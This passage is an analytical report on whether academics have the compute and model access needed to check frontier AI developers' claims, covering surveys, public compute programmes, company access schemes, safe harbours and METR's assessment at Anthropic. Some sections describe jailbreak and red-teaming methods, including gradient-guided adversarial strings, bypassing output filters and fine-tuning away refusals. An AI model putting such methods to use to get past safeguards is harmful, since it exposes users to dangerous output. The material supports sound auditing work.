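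| Job | Operations | Four A100s | 1,100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 1 day | 2 minutes |
| Run a billion tokens of tests through that model | 1.4 × 10^20 | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Use a model of that size for an automated search of 50 billion tokens | 7 × 10^21 | 5 months | 4 hours |
| Repeat the training of IBM's Granite 3.0 8B | 5.7 × 10^23 | 36 years | 15 days |
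| Repeat a training run at California's threshold | 10^26 | 6,400 years | 7 years |

The real times could be much longer. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, compared estimates like these with measured training speeds. With default settings, training took about six times as long as estimates that assumed full utilisation. At a sixth of top speed, the frontier training run would take about 15,000 years and the tests about eight days. Utilisation can be even lower when a model writes long answers, because it produces them one token at a time. At 5% utilisation, the tests would take almost four weeks, which is still feasible for a research group willing to wait.

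Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on four of the larger A100s, with 320 gigabytes between them. A trillion-parameter model would take up 2,000 gigabytes, and running it would require at least 25 of these chips. Ordinary fine-tuning takes several times as much memory as running a model, so the group with four chips would have to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model with a method that adjusts only a small number of weights.

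A small group that has the model can therefore do much of the testing that matters for accountability. It could count how often the model refuses requests, fine-tune it to stop refusing, or look at its internal activity. Automated testing, however, can use almost any amount of compute, because a longer search may find a rarer failure.

No single university could realistically build an open rival to a frontier model or repeat a frontier training run. Even Harvard would need the whole Kempner cluster for seven years, and by then the result would interest few people. Researchers could instead train a version at 1% of the scale, which would take that cluster about a month. If the developer had disclosed enough about its method, they could then judge whether its compute figure was plausible.

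To find out why a model behaves as it does, researchers also need to train models, often several versions that differ in one respect. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text. Researchers first credited its success largely to its training objective, but controlled experiments later showed that the objective had been given too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues think such corrections would come sooner if more groups could afford the experiments.

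### How far universities have fallen behind

Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 650 notable machine learning models and identified those in the top quarter for compute at the time. Academic labs built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The decline is steepest for the largest general-purpose models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone built 16 and academics working alone built one.

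Newer counts show the same trend, although they cover all notable models rather than only the largest. Companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and academics produced 15, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Companies' share was over 90% in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026).

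These figures show who builds models, but not who checks them. A paper that exposes a serious flaw in a company's model does not add to academia's count, which includes only notable models that academics trained.

Klyman and colleagues note that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week of 2024 that Meta announced a purchase of 350,000. Harvard is now considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster as large as its Kempner cluster, which might double the university's AI capacity. Even so, the two clusters together would have less than 1% as many chips as Meta's purchase.

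*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines large computing systems at more than 50 American institutions. It estimates that capacity grows by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and other federally funded centres, and 78% in industry. If these rates continued, the ratio of industry's capacity to universities' would grow by half every year and tenfold in less than six years.

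The rates are only a rough guide. Shu and colleagues leave out cloud services and clusters below both of their size thresholds, so they miss some of the computing power academics use. Their categories also overlap. They describe Frontera, at the University of Texas at Austin, as a university system, although it serves researchers nationwide. Its planned successor should be about ten times as powerful, and one machine that size could greatly change the growth rate for universities.

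AI researchers get only part of the capacity of university supercomputers, which also serve climate scientists, chemists and many others. Compute is very unevenly spread among universities. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of the users of shared national computing systems between 2014 and 2023, and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

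### What academics have, and what they do with it

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster three out of five or lower. Some complained of waiting two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines.

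Respondents' access to computing power varied enormously. One, at an American liberal arts college, had a desktop computer with four consumer-grade GPUs and no cluster. Another, in Switzerland, was expecting the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

The survey is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents by word of mouth and through Twitter and academic Slack channels. Researchers annoyed about their hardware may have been more likely to answer. About 60% of respondents were PhD students, who may not know everything their department could offer. Even so, the survey has become a standard source, and Allen and Taufer were still citing its figures in November 2026.

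*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports the typical figure. It examined 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Among the papers that stated how many GPUs they used, the median was four. The average was 46 because a few projects used far more.

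Hao and colleagues compared papers by topic, method and stage of development. Only papers about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than others. Papers on security, which include attempts to break models' defences, used somewhat fewer GPUs at the median than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. These results fit the calculation above, in which training needs far more compute than testing.

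These figures probably understate how much compute the research took. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, so researchers aren't very open about compute either. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 lead authors. They could compare an author's answer with the published figure for 140 papers, and in 46% of these the author said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some published figures left out GPUs used for experiments that did not make it into the paper. A study of accepted papers also can't count papers that were never written because researchers lacked the compute.

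Academics can sometimes make up for missing hardware by choosing more efficient software settings. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small open language model, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100 GPUs could do the same job in 18 days with the most efficient settings they found, compared with 41 days with default settings. They extrapolated these figures from a few timed training steps.

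The same method gives 170 days for the version with 6.9 billion parameters, which is about a tenth the size of the model in the testing example. Clever software can let an ordinary research group run small training experiments, but it can't make up for a computing shortage of several orders of magnitude.

### A survey that found talent and data scarcer

Most arguments for academic access to compute come from people who study large models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in general and got a different answer. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's responses from 533 people in the United States, 410 of whom completed the questionnaire. Two-thirds of those 410 worked in academia and most of the others in industry.

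| Question | People and skills | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this very or extremely important to the success of your most significant recent project? | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| If your budget doubled, would you spend on this first? | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

The researchers also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. In the previous two years, 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute.

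The gap between universities and companies was smaller than expected. Academics spent less on their most compute-intensive project than industry researchers did, but they reported about as many GPU hours. The survey did not ask how fast the chips were, so similar hours may not mean similar amounts of computation. The two groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions.

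Brundage and colleagues had named compute as one reason academics were moving to industry. CSET reports in its summary of the survey that most academics did not consider compute a major reason they might leave.

These results are strong evidence that compute is not the main shortage in AI research. They also suggest that if a government bought a cluster, universities might lack the people to use it well. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom academic groups rarely have. Universities also struggle to compete on pay. Klyman and colleagues report that the average computer science professor in the United States earns $113,000 a year, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta receive $335,000.

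In CSET's survey, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they did not have enough compute. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. When asked what the government should provide, 325 people chose grants and 268 chose compute, both ahead of data and technical staff. Some said they preferred grants because they could decide for themselves what to buy.

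#### The heavy users

People who used a lot of compute were significantly more worried about getting enough of it, and academics among the heaviest users were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues warn that offering compute to everyone could widen existing gaps, because heavy users would be the most eager to take it.

They also acknowledge that compute limits progress on foundation models, but conclude that this affects only a small minority of AI researchers. Micah Musser, lead author of CSET's longer report on the survey, made a similar point in The Hill and urged policymakers to attend to the whole field "and not just to a few important but anomalous language models".

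That is sensible advice for a government that wants to promote AI research in general, but accountability for frontier developers is about those few models. A typical roboticist may have all the compute they need even if nobody outside OpenAI can check its system cards.

#### The date and the sample

The CSET survey is too old to show how researchers feel about compute today, because most of it was done in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Hao and colleagues' data, foundation model papers rose from 2% of papers accepted at the eight conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024, so the "small minority" has grown a great deal. Work on foundation models doesn't always require a huge cluster, though. Only 13% of the foundation model papers focused on pre-training, and the median was still four GPUs.

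The respondents were also fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 researchers CSET had identified. Very few of them used large amounts of compute, so Gelles and colleagues had to combine their top two categories, which together cover everything above 50,000 GPU-hours. Hardly anyone in the survey can have worked on the scale of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, which took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train.

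#### Had academics already adapted?

Gelles and Kinoshita suggested an explanation for their results in an interview, AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They think academics with little compute have already chosen subfields and projects that don't need much, and so worry about it less than policymakers expect. One person in the survey described doing this: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

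If they are right, the survey underestimates how much the shortage limits research. People who switched years ago to topics that need less compute won't report that they recently abandoned a project for lack of it, and nobody can count the tests of large models that they would otherwise have run.

No survey could count against this explanation if complaints about compute show a shortage and an absence of complaints shows that people have adapted to one. A fairer test is to ask what researchers would do with more resources. When CSET asked about a doubled budget, only about a fifth of respondents put compute first. But for a group with four GPUs, a doubled budget might mean eight, which would open up few new kinds of research. CSET did not ask what people would do with a hundred times as much.

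### Newer evidence from Britain

The British government is expanding its AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, and has commissioned several reviews of it. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that capacity met users' demand during the period one review covered. The reviewers added that demand was starting to reach the system's limits as the government allocated more time to start-ups.

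This is evidence against a severe shortage among applicants, but it leaves out people who never applied, perhaps because they had already chosen smaller projects.

A separate review forecasts that British demand for AI compute will grow from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The forecast is hard to believe, because even the current figure would require about 4 million H100s running all year. The review also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of demand, which would take more than 500,000 H100s. That is over five times the 100,000 that xAI was using in 2024 to train Grok, its main model.

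The review's user survey is more informative, although it probably over-represents people who already use the national machines. Almost half of all users relied on local or private clusters. National facilities provided just under a third of the compute British academics used, which makes them an important source but not the main one.

### Is access to models the scarcer input?

Some people object that outsiders mainly lack access to the models, not chips. No amount of compute will let a university run a model whose weights the developer keeps secret, and most of the leading American models are now closed in this way. When Brundage and colleagues proposed local testing in 2020, they discussed the hardware it would need but said little about how academics would get access to the model.

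Researchers' choice of models is consistent with this objection. Hao and colleagues found that the models appearing most often in papers were from Meta's Llama family, whose weights anyone can download. Besiroglu and colleagues report that after Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

But a shortage of compute could also explain why open models are popular, since an open model both gives researchers deeper access and saves them the cost of training one. The BERT papers show that academics will study a model closely if they can get it, but not whether they had been missing access or compute.

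It is more useful to ask what each kind of check requires:

| Check | Access needed | Compute needed | What is usually scarcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a published test on a small open model | A download | A few chips | Neither |
| Test a closed model as the public uses it | An account, with generous query limits | Very little, because the developer's chips do the work | Access |
| Test a closed model with its refusals removed | The developer's permission | Little, if the developer runs the model | Access |
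| Study the inside of a very large open model | A download | Dozens of chips | Compute |
| Search an open model for rare failures | A download | Up to a whole cluster | Compute |
| Repeat a frontier training run | The method and the data | Thousands of chips | Both |

The objection seems right for the most important claims in a frontier system card. Only the developer can provide a version of a closed model with its refusals removed, and a university cluster could not have replaced the inside access that METR's evaluator had at Anthropic.

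Compute becomes more important once outsiders have access to a model. Most academic groups could not run a trillion-parameter model even if its developer gave them the weights. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several machines. The developer could offer researchers its own hardware instead, but it could then limit what they did and perhaps monitor their work.

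Besiroglu and colleagues recommend more public computing for research on safety and interpretability, along with structured access, in which researchers use a model under controls set by the developer without receiving a copy. They leave several questions open, including how tight the controls can be before they prevent thorough research, and how to keep the best-known universities from getting most of the places. Where academics still can't do the checking, they would turn to independent auditors.

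Researchers in the CSET survey chose among grants, compute, data, technical staff and guidelines. Deeper access to commercial models was not an option, so the results can't show which input researchers would rather have.

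## What programmes that offer compute or model access deliver

Governments mostly offer researchers computing time, while AI companies mostly offer them accounts for using their models. A few programmes support research on the models themselves, but most exist to speed up science in general. They usually count the awards they make rather than the results of the research.

### The National AI Research Resource

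The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. NAIRR largely matches applicants with time on existing university and government supercomputers, and with credits and software from companies. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot, which started in January 2024, connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years.

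The NAIRR pilot's capacity is modest. The slides *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) list five federally supported systems with many older GPUs and a total of 1,360 H100-class chips. That is only slightly more than Harvard's Kempner cluster has, and scientists outside the pilot use some of the same machines.

Getting a full-sized allocation takes several steps:

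1. The applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, which must calculate how much computing the project needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds held about once a month.
3. A committee matches the successful projects to resources. Every provider has a representative on it, including the companies.
4. Applicants hear the result within three months, and setting up their access takes another one to three weeks.
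5. They have 12 months to use the allocation, must make their results open, and must file progress reports.

Three months is a long wait for anyone who wants to check a new model's system card, because the developer may soon replace the model. A smaller "start-up" award takes two weeks to approve, but it lasts at most three months and covers a single resource.

A full allocation can support a great deal of testing. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours. Even on A100s, that would be enough to run a billion tokens of tests through a 70-billion-parameter model about 160 times, but it would provide only about 4% of the compute needed to repeat the training of IBM's Granite 3.0 8B.

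The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026). In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent operations centre with a partner in Texas. The operations centre will build a national portal, train users and coordinate the providers. The money will not buy chips because it does not cover research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for bids.

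An earlier roadmap, described on Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* page, called for $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year, compared with $7 million a year for the operations centre. According to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*, Congress had not authorised a full-scale version when NSF announced the competition to run the centre. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer wrote that the centre was still defining how a permanent resource would work.

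### California, Britain and Europe

| Programme | Main capacity | Who can use it | Size of an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | 1,360 H100-class chips on shared systems, older GPUs, company credits | Universities, non-profits, public agencies and some small companies in the US | Up to 12 months; amount depends on the proposal |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet | Undecided | Undecided |
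| AI Research Resource (Britain) | 5,448 Nvidia superchips in Isambard-AI, about 1,000 Intel GPUs in Dawn | Academics, public bodies and start-ups | Varies by call |
| AI Factories (European Union) | Shared supercomputers, including JUPITER, with about 24,000 Nvidia superchips | Companies, especially small ones; academics through separate calls | Up to 5,000 GPU-hours for a trial and 50,000 on the fast track, with larger awards possible |

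CalCompute is still a plan. SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest groups and technical experts to design it, but only once the Legislature provides money. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost, who might pay, who should govern it and how to choose its users. The law calls for a publicly owned platform, preferably within the University of California, with staff to help people use it. It does not reserve any capacity for testing frontier models.

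Britain has much more hardware for its size. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about four times as many H100-class chips as the five NAIRR systems, although the US Department of Energy runs far larger machines under separate programmes. Europe's AI Factories are mainly industrial policy, giving small companies free computing time to develop AI products. A university group that wanted to evaluate an American company's model would compete for time with many other kinds of science.

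### How much goes to checking AI?

None of these programmes appears to publish what share of its computing time goes to safety, evaluation or interpretability research. NAIRR's changing priorities suggest that such work has become less central. Its first call for proposals put "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" ahead of other topics, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. The first 35 projects included studies of language model safety, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*.

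By September 2025 the NAIRR pilot had six focus areas. One combined "interpretability, security and trust" with AI methods for scientific discovery, and the other five covered automation, sensitive data, simulations, open-source tools and workforce training. The task force that planned NAIRR had recommended setting aside resources for research on trustworthy AI, and Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022) supported the proposal.

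An outsider could estimate the share, because the NAIRR website lists each project's title, abstract and resources. Counting the projects would be fairly easy, but measuring their share of the resources would be harder, since some awards are in GPU-hours and others in tokens, credits or dollars.

The nearest published estimate is for research grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined a random sample of AI grants from NSF's computing directorate between 2018 and 2022, and estimated that 10–15% of the money supported trustworthy AI. That category includes privacy, fairness and robustness, so it would cover a project to make a medical image classifier more reliable. The share that helps anyone check a frontier developer's claims must be smaller.

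Britain has made the clearest provision for testing frontier models. When the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource. But the institute is part of the government, and academics don't get the same priority.

### Credits and seats from AI companies

Companies offer academics two kinds of support that are easy to confuse. Some programmes support research about AI models, such as tests of whether a model can be made to deceive its users. Others help scientists use the models in their own work, such as analysing a genome.

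| Programme | What researchers get | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months | Studying models |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | API credits | Studying models |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, July 2026 | A year of access close to the $200-a-month plan | Using models in science |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, November 2026 | Free ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan | Using models in science |
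| Anthropic's Team plan for scientists | 10,000 free or discounted seats | Using models in science |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | API credits for selected projects | Using models in science |

According to the grants directory Granted AI, OpenAI's credits support work on alignment, fairness, interpretability, robustness and misuse, with priority for early-stage researchers who have little money. The awards are small. One of Michael and Middelkoop's sample requests uses prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a billion tokens of test conversations, split evenly between input and output, would cost about $10,000. A $1,000 award would cover a tenth of that.

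OpenAI promised free ChatGPT access to 100,000 academic researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) valued each seat at roughly a year of the $200-a-month plan, or $2,400. At list prices, a scientist using ChatGPT to analyse data could therefore receive more than twice the maximum credit award for studying ChatGPT's safety.

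By 10 August more than 13,000 people had applied. Each could invite up to four collaborators, so the applications covered up to 65,000 seats. OpenAI decided to choose the first 10,000 by lottery. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* doubled the target to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. These grants are less valuable than the earlier ones because they are for ChatGPT Plus and allow only two collaborators.

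Anthropic's programmes for scientists have a similar purpose. The company's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes support for hundreds of projects in biology, medicine, physics, chemistry, climate science and mathematics. The list does not include research on AI.

A seat on a chat product is poorly suited to testing a model. Systematic tests need thousands of automated queries to a fixed version of the model, whereas a company can change a chat product at any time and limit how heavily people use it. Even API credits normally give only black-box access. Scientists who use a model every day may well notice its mistakes, and OpenAI's July offer included computer scientists, some of whom may study the model itself. But a company that counted its science seats as evidence of openness to scrutiny would greatly overstate how many people were checking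 its work.

### From award to use

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) studies what Lavinda calls the "authorization gap" between receiving an award of model access or compute and being able to use it. Lavinda, a chemist, collected 15 programmes that offer academics AI models or compute, and ten met the study's criteria. Of those ten, six came from OpenAI and Anthropic, three came from universities or groups of universities, and one was NAIRR.

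Two separate AI-assisted passes coded each programme's public documents using the same codebook. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements that only a researcher's institution could meet, but both passes found just three across all ten programmes. Most programmes also explained clearly who could apply. They were much vaguer about what happened next:

| What the public documents left out | First pass | Second pass |
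|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Any measure of use or outcome | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Who is liable for use and for added participants | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A clear path from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last row is the least reliable because it includes programmes where a barrier was only possible or the wording was unclear, and because the two passes gave the same detailed classification for only five of the ten. So it does not show that nine programmes in ten have a barrier.

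A programme may also have a rule that doesn't appear in the documents Lavinda captured. Both passes recorded NAIRR's duration as unstated, but the programme's training slides and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page give it as 12 months. NAIRR requires progress reports and a final report from each project, so NSF should have some information about outcomes, and the problem may be that it publishes too little of it.

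Lavinda's second study followed a single award, a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team at an American university. University policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda, who led the team, asked the department for permission to use the workspace with only public or unrestricted information. The system issued a ticket, but nobody had given a substantive answer after 18 days, and the university had still not replied when the paper came out.

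This case shows how an award can count as delivered while the planned work waits for permission, but not how often that happens. Lavinda, the only author, was also a participant in the dispute, and eighteen days is not very long for a university to review a new supplier. The study is probably most useful for its list of what programmes should measure, including how many awards lead to any use, how long that takes, and whether the work is still going after 90 days. Programmes that support research on frontier models could also track whether recipients published anything about a developer's claims.

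Public computing systems can have a similar gap between capacity and use. The National Research Platform is a network of more than 1,400 GPUs, led by the same university that will host NAIRR's operations centre. *The National Research Platform* (2025) reports that the network's GPUs were busy only 21% of the time on average, rising to 31% after the network introduced reservations for its A100s. Researchers can queue for the best chips while older ones sit idle, so better scheduling can sometimes help as much as new hardware.

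### Why black-box access is too little for an audit

Researchers who receive compute or credits still have only black-box access to closed models. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors with only this access will miss important problems.

Testers without access to a model's weights have to search for failures mostly by trial and error, for example by trying thousands of phrasings to see which ones produce a forbidden answer. A tester with the weights can calculate how each small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of that answer, make the most promising change, and repeat. This finds failures faster, and it finds some that no human would think of, such as strings of apparent nonsense.

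Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may refuse a request because the model has learned to, or because a separate filter blocked the answer. The two systems look equally safe from outside, but if only the filter prevents harmful answers, anyone who bypasses it has a dangerous model. Asking the model why it refused helps little, because its explanation may not match what happened inside.

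Casper and colleagues also want auditors to be able to fine-tune models, and to see training data, documentation and internal test results so that they know where to look.

The argument for deeper access is stronger when the aim is to show that a model is safe than when it is to show that it is dangerous. One harmful answer through an ordinary account proves that the model can give it, and many well-known flaws were found this way, but even a thousand refusals are much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Researchers can also get some of the benefits of white-box methods by working on open models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to design attack strings, some of which also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. An auditor can't rely on this, however, because a string may fail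 on the closed model only because the two models differ.

Casper and colleagues suggest preventing leaks by having auditors run their methods through a restricted interface or in a secure room at the company, under a confidentiality agreement. The company would still control the machines, the schedule and sometimes the results.

### Shared access to the inside of open models

The main obstacle to using large open models is GPU memory rather than permission. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs at least 11 of the larger (80 GB) A100 GPUs just to load.

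The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded with $9 million from the NSF, lets many researchers share one loaded copy of a model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *NNsight and NDIF*. A researcher uses an ordinary laptop to write a short program specifying which internal values to read or change while the model runs. For example, the program might record the activity in one layer as the model processes a question, replace it with activity from a different question, and check whether the answer changes. The service runs the program on its own chips and sends back only the values the researcher requested.

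Sharing chips works because most experiments need the model for only a few seconds. A group that rented its own chips would also pay for them while its members planned the next experiment.

The service seems a better use of public money for this purpose than giving every group its own hardware. But it can host only models whose weights are available, so what its users learn about Llama may not apply to a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer could run similar software on its own servers and let approved researchers study a closed model without downloading it.

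### Account bans and legal threats

Researchers with compute and an account can still lose the account for testing a model's safety. The tests often require them to try to bypass the model's safeguards, which terms of service usually forbid. Automated systems that look for requests about weapons also can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film illustrator Reid Southen report in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) that Midjourney banned Southen after he tested whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from films. He opened two more accounts to continue the work, and the company banned those as well.

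In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose that AI companies offer researchers two protections. Under the **legal safe harbour**, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules for reporting flaws responsibly. Under the **technical safe harbour**, it would also protect these researchers from account suspension, because a promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher who has lost access. The company could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers an independent and transparent way to appeal.

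Attackers might claim to be researchers. Approval by a trusted body would reduce much of this risk, and the proposal protects only people who follow the disclosure rules. It would probably still exclude some capable testers who don't belong to a university.

More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour for AI research. Companies have adopted the idea only in part. Several had already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, but Longpre and colleagues point out that Meta and Anthropic kept sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith, and researchers can't know in advance how a company will use it. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt for their own systems.

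In 2024 some researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks, so that they could legally test AI models for bias and other harms. The office recommended against the exemption, which would not have restored a suspended account, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the ban.

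Nobody has a good measure of how much research these threats prevent. Longpre and colleagues drew on their own experience of testing models, and researchers who abandon a project for fear of a ban rarely publish that they did. Academics still regularly publish attacks on commercial models, so the threats don't stop everyone. They probably matter most to junior researchers without a university lawyer and to people whose other work depends on the same account.

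### Depending on the companies being studied

Even public programmes rely on AI companies. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* shows that NAIRR's suppliers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. These companies can therefore have representatives on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to hide their projects from the other partners. This protects researchers who need a supercomputer to test an open model, but those who need credits for OpenAI's models can hardly hide their projects from OpenAI.

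There is no published evidence that a company has used its place on the committee to block a critical project. Researchers may still avoid proposing such projects if they expect to need the company's help again.

Company contributions can also stop. The slides from September 2025 and January 2026 both list the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", which left three other cloud suppliers. A researcher who had planned a long study on one of the paused services would have had to move the study.

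Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, pools public and company money. OpenAI committed $7.5 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed, according to Granted AI. Grants in the second round were to range from £50,000 to £1 million. Pooling the money makes it harder for any one company to punish a researcher whose results it dislikes. But companies have a much stronger commercial interest in better alignment methods than in paying someone to show that their system cards are wrong.

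Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, has argued for public provision since 2019. It warns that without federal support, academics will rely more on private money, which often favours short-term applications. Stanford HAI quoted John Etchemendy, one of its directors, as saying that a lack of computing and data leaves the frontiers of AI "exclusively in the hands of the most resourced". These arguments are mainly about innovation, and they come from a university that would benefit from federal support.

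The accountability case for public funding is narrower and, for frontier models, more convincing. A public funder doesn't lose customers when a model does badly in a test, and a developer can't cut off researchers' access to computers it doesn't own. Public money could also pay for API access at the normal price, so researchers would not need a favour from the company they were testing.

A government that wants its country's AI companies to win may be reluctant to fund their critics. NAIRR initially put safety first, but its operations centre now describes itself as aligned with the White House's Genesis Mission to speed up scientific discovery. Peer review and long-term funding would give researchers some protection, but NAIRR's awards last only a year.

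Public ownership also doesn't override a developer's terms of service, but a national programme could bargain over them more effectively than one professor can. NAIRR has more than 25 private-sector partners, according to NSF, and it could ask those that supply models not to suspend its users for good-faith testing. Dahan and colleagues mention no such protection in their guidance for applicants.

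## Cases in which outsiders tested developers' claims

Records of access programmes rarely show whether anyone used the access to check a developer's claim. Individual cases can show this, because a reader can follow a claim from publication to the company's response. In the best-documented recent cases, the outsiders ranged from a team that spent eleven weeks inside a company to researchers with an ordinary account and a few chips.

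### METR at Anthropic: how much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic publishes risk reports on the dangers of its own models. In its August 2026 report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

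To estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The work needed no computing cluster.

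Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

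The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by Epoch AI, that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score grew before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
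| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the second row gives a better idea of the overall uncertainty. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look more impressive than it was.

Inside access did help to test whether progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that it had. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to believe.

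METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of that figure.

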